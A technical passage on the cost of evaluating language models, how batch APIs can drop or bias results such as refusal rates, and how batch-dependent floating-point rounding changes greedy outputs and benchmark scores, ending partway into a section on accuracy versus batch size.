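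Time limits are another hazard. Items that reach a limit still get a score, almost always "incorrect", according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. A limit of 15 minutes per item may be reasonable with ordinary requests, but in batch mode, waiting in the queue could use up that time after a turn or two of most agent tasks, which would lower the model's score.

Evaluators can get a lower price without 40 separate waits. OpenAI's flex processing, which Inspect supports, offers batch prices for ordinary requests on some models, but responses are slower and the service is occasionally unavailable. Anthropic can run its own tools, including web search and code execution, inside a single batch request, so an agent that needs only those tools can take many steps in one job. This doesn't work for tasks that use the evaluator's own sandbox, because the provider has to send each command back to the evaluator.

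### The size of published bills

Evaluators also spend the most money on agent tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service. The 21,730 runs of individual tasks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. In the worked bill above, an item at the standard price costs 1.8 cents, about a hundredth as much.

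Batch jobs would have been a poor way to save half of the $40,000, even though that is a substantial sum. Kapoor and Stroebl built their system to run tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which reduced evaluation time from weeks to hours. Waiting for a batch job at every turn would have lost much of the time saved.

The cost of testing one agent varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked at 242 runs of agents on whole benchmarks, mostly from the same leaderboard, which cost about $46,000 in total. It reports that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. A single run on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829 before any saving from caching. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one over SWE-bench Multimodal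 at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. A laboratory that repeats such a pass dozens of times during development could spend tens of thousands of dollars.

The choice of agent software can affect cost much more than a 50 percent discount. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the cost of identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 in Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent configurations.

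*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 task runs on 54 models by October 2026, but many combinations of model, benchmark and agent software were still missing because of the expense. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. At that scale, a 50 percent discount on the single-turn work alone would pay for many repeat runs.

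### Missing results

A batch job can finish without a result for every item, and the missing items may differ from the rest. Anthropic marks a request as expired if the job reaches its 24-hour limit before the request can be sent to the model. Because an expired request never reaches the model, the model's answer can't have caused the loss. Which requests expire depends on the order in which the provider processes them, and Anthropic says only that they can run in any order.

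OpenAI cancels requests that are unfinished when the window closes. If the model is already answering some of them at that point, long answers are more likely to be lost than short ones. Neither company's batch documentation gives an expiry rate, so evaluators have to count how many of their requests expire.

Suppose the laboratory's 10,000 prompts are in a file sorted by topic, with ten topics of 1,000 prompts each. The model would refuse 4,000 of them, including 950 of the 1,000 about weapons, which come last. If the provider works through the file in order and the last 1,000 requests expire, the results contain 3,050 refusals in 9,000 answers. The measured refusal rate is then 33.9 percent instead of 40.0, and there are no results for weapons. This error is a bias, because repeating the run under the same conditions would produce it again.

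Splitting the file into smaller jobs doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluation software fills jobs in file order, each job of 100 contains prompts on a single topic, and losing a few jobs can still remove much of that topic. This is true even if the provider runs each job's requests in random order. On the Gemini API, an expired job returns nothing, so all 100 results are lost.

Shuffling the items before creating the jobs turns most of this bias into noise. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items then go missing, each topic loses about 100. The standard error that the loss adds to the refusal rate is

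√[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ],

where N is the number of items, n is the number of results that came back, and p is the refusal rate. With N = 10,000, n = 9,000 and p = 0.4, this is 0.16 percentage points, compared with the 6.1-point error in the sorted file. UK AISI's *inspect ai* lists an option called sample_shuffle for this purpose. Shuffling doesn't help if long answers are more likely to go missing, because those items are at a disadvantage wherever they are in the file.

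The evaluator should next count the results by topic and match them to items by identifier. Anthropic and OpenAI may return results out of order, so matching by line number could attach answers to the wrong prompts. If items are still missing when the laboratory publishes its score, it can report the full range of possible values. With 1,000 items missing in the sorted example, the true refusal rate could be from 30.5 percent, if the model would have answered them all, to 40.5 percent, if it would have refused them all.

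Evaluation software can complete a run despite a loss of this size. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect leaves failed items out of the score. By default it stops the run at the first such error, but evaluators can set it to stop only when more than, say, 10 percent of items fail. With that setting, if expired requests count as errors, the run that lost all 1,000 weapons prompts would finish with a warning and a refusal rate of 33.9 percent.

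The missing items should then go into a new job. Inspect's eval-retry command repeats only the failed items and keeps the finished ones. UK AISI warns that automatic retries can distort results, because items that tend to cause errors get extra chances to succeed. This concern applies to requests that failed after the model had begun to answer, and for those UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether retried items have different results from the others. Requests that expired before reaching the model don't raise this concern, since the new job is their first attempt.

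Evaluators who resubmit items missing from a batch job should record which results came from the second job. If they resubmit those items as ordinary requests to save time, any difference in behaviour between the batch and ordinary endpoints would affect only those items. On the Gemini API, they also need to check that the first submission failed, because sending the same job twice creates two jobs.

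## Why the same prompt can give different results in different batches

Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt can produce different answers in different batches, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and a scale. Thinking Machines gives an example using decimal numbers with three significant digits, where 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits to store.

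The order of additions matters because each result is rounded. For example, the exact sum of 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1242. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding from left to right gives 1230, because 1230 + 4 = 1234 rounds back to 1230 every time. Adding in pairs gives 1240, because (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) becomes 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds up. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

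The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. BF16 and FP16 both take up 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for the mantissa, the part that holds the significant digits. FP32 takes up 32 bits and rounds much more finely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1, where the order of addition changes the result in BF16 but not in FP32. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes second in the sum, the total stays at 1 because each small number is less than half of the step.

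In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how much the format matters for batching. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on the same texts both alone and in a batch of 32. They compared the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities, at 32,640 positions.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Step between numbers from 1 to 2 | Step between numbers from 8 to 16 | Positions where the top token changed |
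|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 | 0 |

The smallest nonzero change observed in the gap between the top two logits was 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078 in FP16. This is the eightfold difference expected from FP16's three extra mantissa bits. In each format, about half of the gaps didn't change at all, because rounding removed errors smaller than the spacing between representable values.

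Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in long answers. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. The text of the answer varied across these combinations for over 90 percent of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2 percent in FP32. BF16 is still the usual choice because FP32 needs twice the memory.

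### How the batch changes the order

A GPU has many cores that work at the same time, and a fast kernel is designed to keep all of them busy. When a batch has many requests, the kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When there are only a few, it may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial results, which is called a split reduction.

*CoRun* shows how batch size can change a result, using the example of a GPU with two cores that sums four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the request runs alone, one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. In a batch of four, each core handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. If the numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and every sum is rounded to three significant digits, the same request gets 1240 alone and 1230 in the batch.

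Operations that process each number separately generally give the same result in any batch. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in a standard model that add many numbers together, and the batch can affect the results of all three.

**Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest kernel assigns each token to one core. If the batch has fewer tokens than the GPU has cores, a faster kernel splits each token's sum across several cores.

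**Matrix multiplication** computes each output number as a sum of products, often thousands of them. The kernel divides the output into tiles, for example of 128 by 128 numbers, and gives each tile to a core. During decoding, a layer with 4,096 outputs per token needs only 32 such tiles for a batch of 32 requests, too few to occupy a large GPU. The kernel can then split each sum across several cores, a method called split-K, which changes the order of addition. The tile size can also change the order, because the GPU has separate instructions for blocks of different sizes and these may add numbers differently. An instruction for 256 rows would waste most of its work on 32 requests. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually avoid these instructions.

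Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in the KV cache. During decoding, each request has only one new token, so a small batch leaves most cores idle unless the kernel splits the cache into parts (split-KV). *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints the code of a kernel that does this. Each request provides eight pieces of work, and for long texts the kernel aims for 528 pieces in total. By that formula, it splits a long cache into 64 parts when the request runs alone, 3 parts in a batch of 32, and doesn't split it in a batch of 66 or more. The target also depends on the average length of the texts in the batch, so longer texts in the other requests can change the split even when the batch size stays the same.

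Splitting a long prompt into chunks can have the same effect. Thinking Machines describe a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It processes a 128-token prompt in four blocks. If the server has already processed 80 of those tokens, the kernel needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the remaining 48, so it adds the same contributions in five groups instead of four. A server may split a prompt at different points depending on its load.

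Batch invariance is the property that rules all this out. Let K(B)ᵢ be a kernel's output for request i in batch B. The kernel is batch-invariant if

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

to the last bit whenever request i in B is the same as request j in B′, whatever else is in the two batches. Few fast kernels meet this standard unless engineers design them to. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written and found that 19 violated it. But floating-point numbers don't make violations inevitable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got bit-identical results at different batch sizes on Apple's GPU software, using the same operation and formats that had produced flips on NVIDIA's.

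Both *CoRun* and Gond et al. point out that most standard kernels do have a weaker property called position invariance. If the shape of the batch stays the same, a request gets the same result in any slot. The meaning of the neighbouring prompts doesn't affect the result, so a question about a frozen Python process gets the same result next to a burglary request as next to a recipe, if the two neighbours have the same length and all else is equal.

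A kernel also has only a few ways of adding numbers, so many batch sizes give the same result. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics at batch sizes 16, 32 and 64. With texts of 384 tokens, batching changed about 54 percent of the logit gaps at batch sizes 8 and 16 but none at 32. With texts of 512 tokens, it changed none at any of these sizes. An evaluator who compared only batch sizes 1 and 32 at either length could wrongly conclude that batching has no effect. In a demonstration, Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and alongside 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 changed the output, starting at token 58.

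### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error changes the next token only if it reverses the order of the top two candidates. If g is the gap between their logits and δ is the change in that gap, the order reverses when g + δ < 0, which means the error must shrink the gap by more than g.

The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the earlier example, where a refusal's first token had a probability of 51 percent and a helpful answer's had 49, the gap is 0.04. That is less than one BF16 step for logits between 8 and 16. Yuan and colleagues show a real case in which a model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75 percent, over "have", with 43.91. Under another running condition, "have" was more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64. The gap shrank from 0.125 to almost zero, a change of two steps in that range.

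Such near-ties account for nearly all flipped tokens. In one FP16 run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 flips, all among the 4.3 percent of positions where the gap was below 0.05. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared GPU types rather than batch sizes and found a median gap of 0.125 at the first token where BF16 texts differed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which compared number formats, concludes that the likelihood of a flip depends mainly on how often the gap is small, and much less on the size of the accumulated error.

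In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes a token in five open models on mathematics and coding problems. They compared each batched answer with a batch-invariant reference and stopped counting at the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12 percent of the replacements were outside the top eight.

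Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, but Chu and colleagues found no such build-up. The difference between the batched KV cache and the reference stayed flat until the first flipped token. In Llama-3.1-8B it then jumped by a factor of more than 40. Long answers are therefore more likely to diverge mainly because they include more near-ties. If each token flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges is

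1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.48 percent, Chu and colleagues' figure for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the chance that the output changes is 2.4 percent for a grader's 5-token verdict and 85 percent for a 400-token answer. The 85 percent figure is probably too high for many kinds of text, because near-ties are likely to cluster in some answers. When Gond and colleagues ran the same model on chat prompts, batched answers typically matched the unbatched ones for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512.

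Once one token differs, the outputs rarely converge again. Gond and colleagues also counted the matching tokens between the first difference and the second, and for most requests the number was close to zero.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued the sentence about Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

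The outputs split into only two groups at token 103, so most of the variety among the 80 texts came later. A grader would accept either birthplace, so a change in the text need not change the label. A flip is more serious when the near-tie is between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer, or between a grader's "yes" and "no".

### The dispute over the cause

Researchers agree that the order of addition matters but have disagreed about what changes it. Yuan and colleagues write that the order is "determined by thread scheduling", meaning it depends on which of the GPU's parallel threads finishes first. Thinking Machines quote a passage from the same paper as an example of a common explanation they consider incomplete.

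The two accounts differ on what happens when the same batch runs twice. The results could differ if thread timing sets the order, but they should be identical if the kernel sets the order according to the batch's shape. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice before batching it, and no token changed in any valid run.

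Thread timing does matter for atomic adds, in which many cores add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. But Thinking Machines and Gond and colleagues both report that the kernels that generate text in a language model don't use them, and Bao and colleagues call them uncommon there. Atomic adds matter more in training, where some kernels still use them for speed.

A server can answer the same prompt differently because the set of requests it processes together changes. It would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same requests at the same moments. Thinking Machines concludes that changing load is the main reason hosted models' answers vary at temperature 0, and expects the same on servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips instead of GPUs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise calls the explanation based on parallel threads and rounding true but incomplete.

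Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this conclusion. They varied the batch size, the GPU type and the number of GPUs, each of which can change the order of addition without differences in thread timing. Their results also explain why two laboratories can get different texts from identical batches on different hardware, which varying load doesn't account for.

Whether the variation comes from batching or thread timing matters to an evaluator because only batching can be controlled. A laboratory running its own server could in principle repeat a run exactly by reproducing the same batches. Setting the same limit on open requests isn't enough, because with continuous batching a small delay in one request changes the batches that follow.

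### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which experts process a token. The model's router scores the experts, each of which has its own weights, and picks the top few. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot, a tiny rounding error can change which one is picked.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured such swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B by processing the same texts with SGLang and with a separate training program. About 10 percent of the router's decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two programs' probabilities differed more than twice as much as they did for a dense model. Making the training program use SGLang's choice of experts removed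 most of this extra difference. Changing programs may affect routing more than changing batch sizes does, so the 10 percent isn't an estimate of the effect of batching.

Some of these models also let requests affect each other without any rounding. They limit how many tokens an expert may process at once, so that no expert becomes a bottleneck. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the limit at

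capacity = γ × N × k / E,

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, k is the number of experts per token, E is the number of experts and γ is a factor that the operator chooses. With 64 tokens, two experts per token, 16 experts and γ = 1, each expert accepts eight tokens. If 12 tokens choose the same expert, the four with the lowest scores go without it. In *OpenMoE* (2024), the tokens that arrive last lose their place instead.

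Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when tokens from different requests compete for the experts' limited places, the model is deterministic only for a whole batch and not for a single request. If an evaluator submits a file sorted by topic, a batch full of chemistry questions could crowd the experts that handle chemistry, and the tokens left without a place would come mainly from those questions. That could bias the chemistry score, so shuffling the items helps.

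Capacity limits don't apply to every mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or inference. Limits probably played no part in the Feynman demonstration either. It used Qwen3-235B, which is a mixture-of-experts model, but changing the kernels was enough to make all the texts identical.

### Padding errors and other bugs

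Servers often pad a batch with filler tokens. In *CoRun*'s example, a server has prepared its kernels for 32 tokens and adds one filler token when only 31 are waiting. A correct mask makes the model ignore the filler, so padding can change only the shape of the batch and hence the rounding. If the mask is wrong, the model processes the filler as part of the prompt. In a static batch, short prompts grouped with long ones get the most filler, so this error could make results on short items systematically worse.

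Other bugs can depend on the batch size. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers. One involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which according to the postmortem sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault that occasionally dropped a token at temperature 0. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper bug.

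Both kinds of bug can change an answer even when the top tokens are not nearly tied. If the most probable token disappears from the list, the model can fail to refuse a request that it would otherwise have refused with 95 percent probability. An evaluator who finds flips where one token was far ahead should therefore suspect a bug before suspecting rounding.

### Whether rounding can shift a score

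Rounding errors do not depend on what a token means. When a refusal and an answer are nearly tied, the error is as likely to favour one as the other. Over many near-ties the changes should roughly cancel, so there is no reason to expect larger batches to make a model refuse more or less often.

Flips may not cancel out over repeated runs. If a laboratory runs the same items twice with exactly the same batch shapes, it gets the same numerical errors and the same flips. A chance imbalance of seven flips in one direction and three in the other would recur in every run and look like bias. Running the items in differently composed batches, or testing new items, would show whether the imbalance persists in the same direction.

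Rounding errors can shift the overall refusal rate when near-ties are unevenly distributed. Suppose that with exact arithmetic the model would refuse 4,000 of the laboratory's 10,000 prompts. Refusing scores only slightly higher than answering in 200 of those cases, and answering scores only slightly higher in 100 of the others. If rounding flips a quarter of each group, 50 refusals become answers and 25 answers become refusals. The expected refusal rate falls from 40.0 to 39.75 percent, even though each rounding error was equally likely to favor either outcome.

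This shift is relative to exact arithmetic. If two batch sizes produce errors of the same typical size, both lower the rate by about 0.25 points, so the expected difference between them is zero. The expected rates differ only if one batch size has larger errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical change from an unbatched run varied by only 3 percent between batch sizes 2 and 64. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities at batch size 8 than at 16 or 32.

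Near-ties may not be evenly distributed, because training affects them. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned models to widen the gap between the top two tokens, token flips on GSM8K fell by 35 percent. An earlier version of their method, which favoured the correct token instead of the model's own first choice, narrowed the median gap from 1.125 to 0.625. Safety training could similarly make many refusals only slightly more likely than an answer, in which case larger rounding errors would tend to lower the refusal rate.

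## Controlled experiments on capability benchmarks

When rounding changes the text of an answer, the benchmark score changes only if the answer switches between right and wrong. The most detailed measurements of this on capability benchmarks come from Yuan and colleagues.

### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues used vLLM to run four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Two were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which work through a problem at length before answering and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could write up to 2,048 tokens. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

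Each model ran on each benchmark in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, all 12 scores would be identical. In BF16, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24 and 1.04 on MATH500. In FP32, it was zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

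It is easy to read the 9.15 points as the effect of batch size, but GPU type and GPU count varied too. The test is also tiny, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems and makes a fresh attempt in every configuration. The standard deviation of its score is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 points.

The observed spread is therefore about what 12 independent attempts at the test would produce, even if no configuration were any better than another.

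The same calculation works for the other benchmarks. If a model's average accuracy on n problems is p, the standard deviation of its accuracy across fresh attempts is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). It is lower when the model always solves some problems and never solves others. The table gives this limit for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, using its average accuracy on A100 GPUs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy | Answers whose text varied | Observed standard deviation | Limit for fresh attempts |
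|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 45.6% | 100% | 9.15 | 9.1 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 86.7% | 99.6% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 182 | 72.7% | 100% | 1.67 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 206 | 28.9% | 100% | 2.28 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 123 | 6.2% | 100% | 1.19 | 2.2 |

The standard deviation for AIME'24 is slightly over the limit, but an estimate from 12 scores is uncertain by about two points. For MATH500, the appendix gives 99.6 percent for BF16 and 5.8 percent for FP32, while the main text gives the figures quoted earlier, over 90 and 2.2 percent. Nearly every answer varied in BF16 by either count, while the score changed by about a point.

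### The share due to batch size

In the appendix, Yuan and colleagues also report the standard deviation of accuracy across the three batch sizes for each GPU type and count, which isolates the effect of batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, it was 3.3 points on two L40S GPUs, 13.5 on four L40S GPUs, 5.8 on two A100s and 5.1 on four A100s. Each standard deviation is calculated from only three scores, which explains much of the difference between them. Averaging the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 7.9 points for batch size alone.

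Another appendix table gives the spread across the four hardware setups at each of three batch sizes, so its entries measure variation from hardware, not batch size. For the same model, the spread on AIME'24 rises from 7.2 points at batch size 8 to 12.6 at 32, but on MATH500 it is largest at batch size 16. Averaging the three variances in the same way gives the effect of hardware alone.

| Model, in BF16 | AIME'24: batch size only | AIME'24: hardware only | AIME'24: all 12 | MATH500: batch size only | MATH500: hardware only | MATH500: all 12 |
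|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.9 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Changing only the batch size moved scores about as much as changing the hardware, and changing both moved them no further. This makes sense if any change in the arithmetic, however small, is enough to make an answer diverge. The FP16 results fit this explanation. FP16's rounding errors are about an eighth the size of BF16's, yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's AIME'24 scores varied more in FP16 (6.0 points) than in BF16 (4.6), and all of its answers diverged in both formats.

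### Why long reasoning answers vary most

Long answers contain more near-ties between tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two candidate tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models. Answers from other models can also diverge early. On MATH500 in BF16, the 12 versions of an answer first differed at token 65 on average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and at token 38 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

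The reasoning model generates far more text after that point, and this text can use a different method, introduce an error or correct one, any of which can change the final answer. The length of its AIME'24 answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the 12 configurations, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of the longer responses may also have reached the token limit before giving an answer.

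Divergence between runs affects the score most on problems that the model sometimes solves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AIME'24 answers all diverged too, but its score varied by only 1.7 points because it failed nearly every problem. Yuan and colleagues suggest that numerical precision has a larger effect on harder problems. Their LiveCodeBench results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only partly fit this, since its score varied less on the hard problems than on the medium ones. The model solved about 6 percent of the hard problems, so few of those results were likely to change between runs.

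Answers to easier problems can change without much effect on the score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 percent of a small model's GSM8K answers differed between batch sizes 1 and 32. Verma counted changes in correctness on the same benchmark, but varied prefix caching (prompt caching on the evaluator's own server) instead of batch size. Prefix caching can also alter the order of addition. On five sets of 200 problems, turning the cache on changed the text of 47 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers. Only 1.5 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4 percent from wrong to right, so about one in 16 of the changed answers also changed in correctness. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 points, well within the variation between the five sets.

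### Results with random sampling

Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0.7, averaging accuracy over 16 or 64 runs of AIME'24 and four runs of MATH500. They used only A100 GPUs for this, which left six configurations. The table gives the standard deviation of average AIME'24 accuracy across those six, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16, 16 runs | BF16, 64 runs | FP32, 16 runs | FP32, 64 runs |
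|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Averaging reduces the spread, as expected if the variation is noise. Averaging over four times as many independent runs would halve the standard deviation. In BF16, the standard deviation fell by factors of 1.4 to 4.6, which is reasonably consistent with halving given that each figure comes from six scores.

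Yuan and colleagues conclude that evaluators may need substantially more runs with BF16 than with FP32, but the data don't clearly support this. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 64 runs, FP32 had twice the spread of BF16, a result the researchers attribute to the small number of problems.

Treating the BF16 spread as extra uncertainty is also problematic. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.25 percent in all six configurations at 64 runs, so the experiment almost certainly used the same random seeds in each configuration. When a rounding error changes an answer that would otherwise have been repeated, the new answer is drawn from nearly the same probabilities. An evaluator who used fresh seeds would see that much variation in any number format. Rounding prevents exact repeats of a sampled run, but it probably has little effect on how many runs an evaluator needs for a given margin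 of error.

### Token probabilities at batch sizes 2 to 16

That argument depends on batching having only a small effect on the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei accelerator. The researchers took ten questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ran each 50 times in BF16 alongside other randomly chosen MMLU questions, at batch sizes 2, 4, 8 and 16. They compared the probabilities of the top ten tokens at each step, up to the first point where any of the 50 outputs differed.

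About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was concentrated in tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but converting them into probabilities shrinks changes near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change Δg in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability p by about

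Δp = p(1 − p) × Δg.

A change of 0.125 in the gap moves a probability of 50 percent by 3.1 points and a probability of 99 percent by 0.12 points.

Fu and colleagues infer that batching can noticeably affect text at temperatures above zero. Batching can change individual answers, but its effect on an average score should be small. If a token's probability moves from 50 to 53 percent, sampling picks that token in about three more runs out of 100, and in another batch the probability may fall instead. With greedy decoding, an equally small change can change which token is chosen. Fu and colleagues did not score the answers, so their experiment can't show whether accuracy changed.

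Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with batch size, while Yuan and colleagues found that larger batches gave more stable probabilities, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found nearly constant errors from batch size 2 to 64. These results may not conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. At a given batch size, Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts on the same GPU, and Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batched text with the same text run alone. The decline in Yuan and colleagues' data is also modest. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the average standard deviation of the top token's probability fell from 0.38 percentage points at batch size 8 to 0.34 at 32.

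### Larger models

There is little evidence on larger models. Fu and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and found about the same variation in token probabilities at every size. If that holds for still larger models, some models' scores would vary more than others' mainly because of answer length and how often the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

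Verma tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, but only by repeating the one-prompt demonstration described earlier, five times for each model. This time, Qwen3-8B gave the same text in every batch, while Qwen3-14B produced two different texts. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B also produced two, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. These models differ in much more than size, and a single unscored prompt doesn't measure accuracy.

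### Multiple-choice scoring

Many capability benchmarks don't need the model to write an answer at all. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluation software can append each option to the question and compute how probable the model finds it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a test of advanced mathematics, gives the formula for an option y with tokens y₁ to yₘ after a question x:

log-likelihood of y = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

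The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, usually after an adjustment so that short options have no advantage. Evaluators can do this with open models, but providers of closed models often don't share the necessary probabilities.

Rounding still changes each term slightly, but the software supplies every token of the option, so a small error can't change the tokens that follow. The chosen option changes only if the top two are nearly tied, whereas a long generated answer can diverge at any of its thousands of tokens.

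The closest measurement comes from *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). On one GPU in BF16, running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most probable next token for 1.0 percent of prompts. If single-letter answers flip at a similar rate, about ten would change on a 1,000-item multiple-choice test. Even if every flip affected the score, and each was equally likely to raise or lower it, the standard deviation of the change in score would be √10, or about three items (0.3 percentage points).

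### Whether accuracy rises or falls with batch size

Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with batch size in any of these experiments. The table gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy with greedy decoding in BF16, averaged over the runs with two and four A100s.

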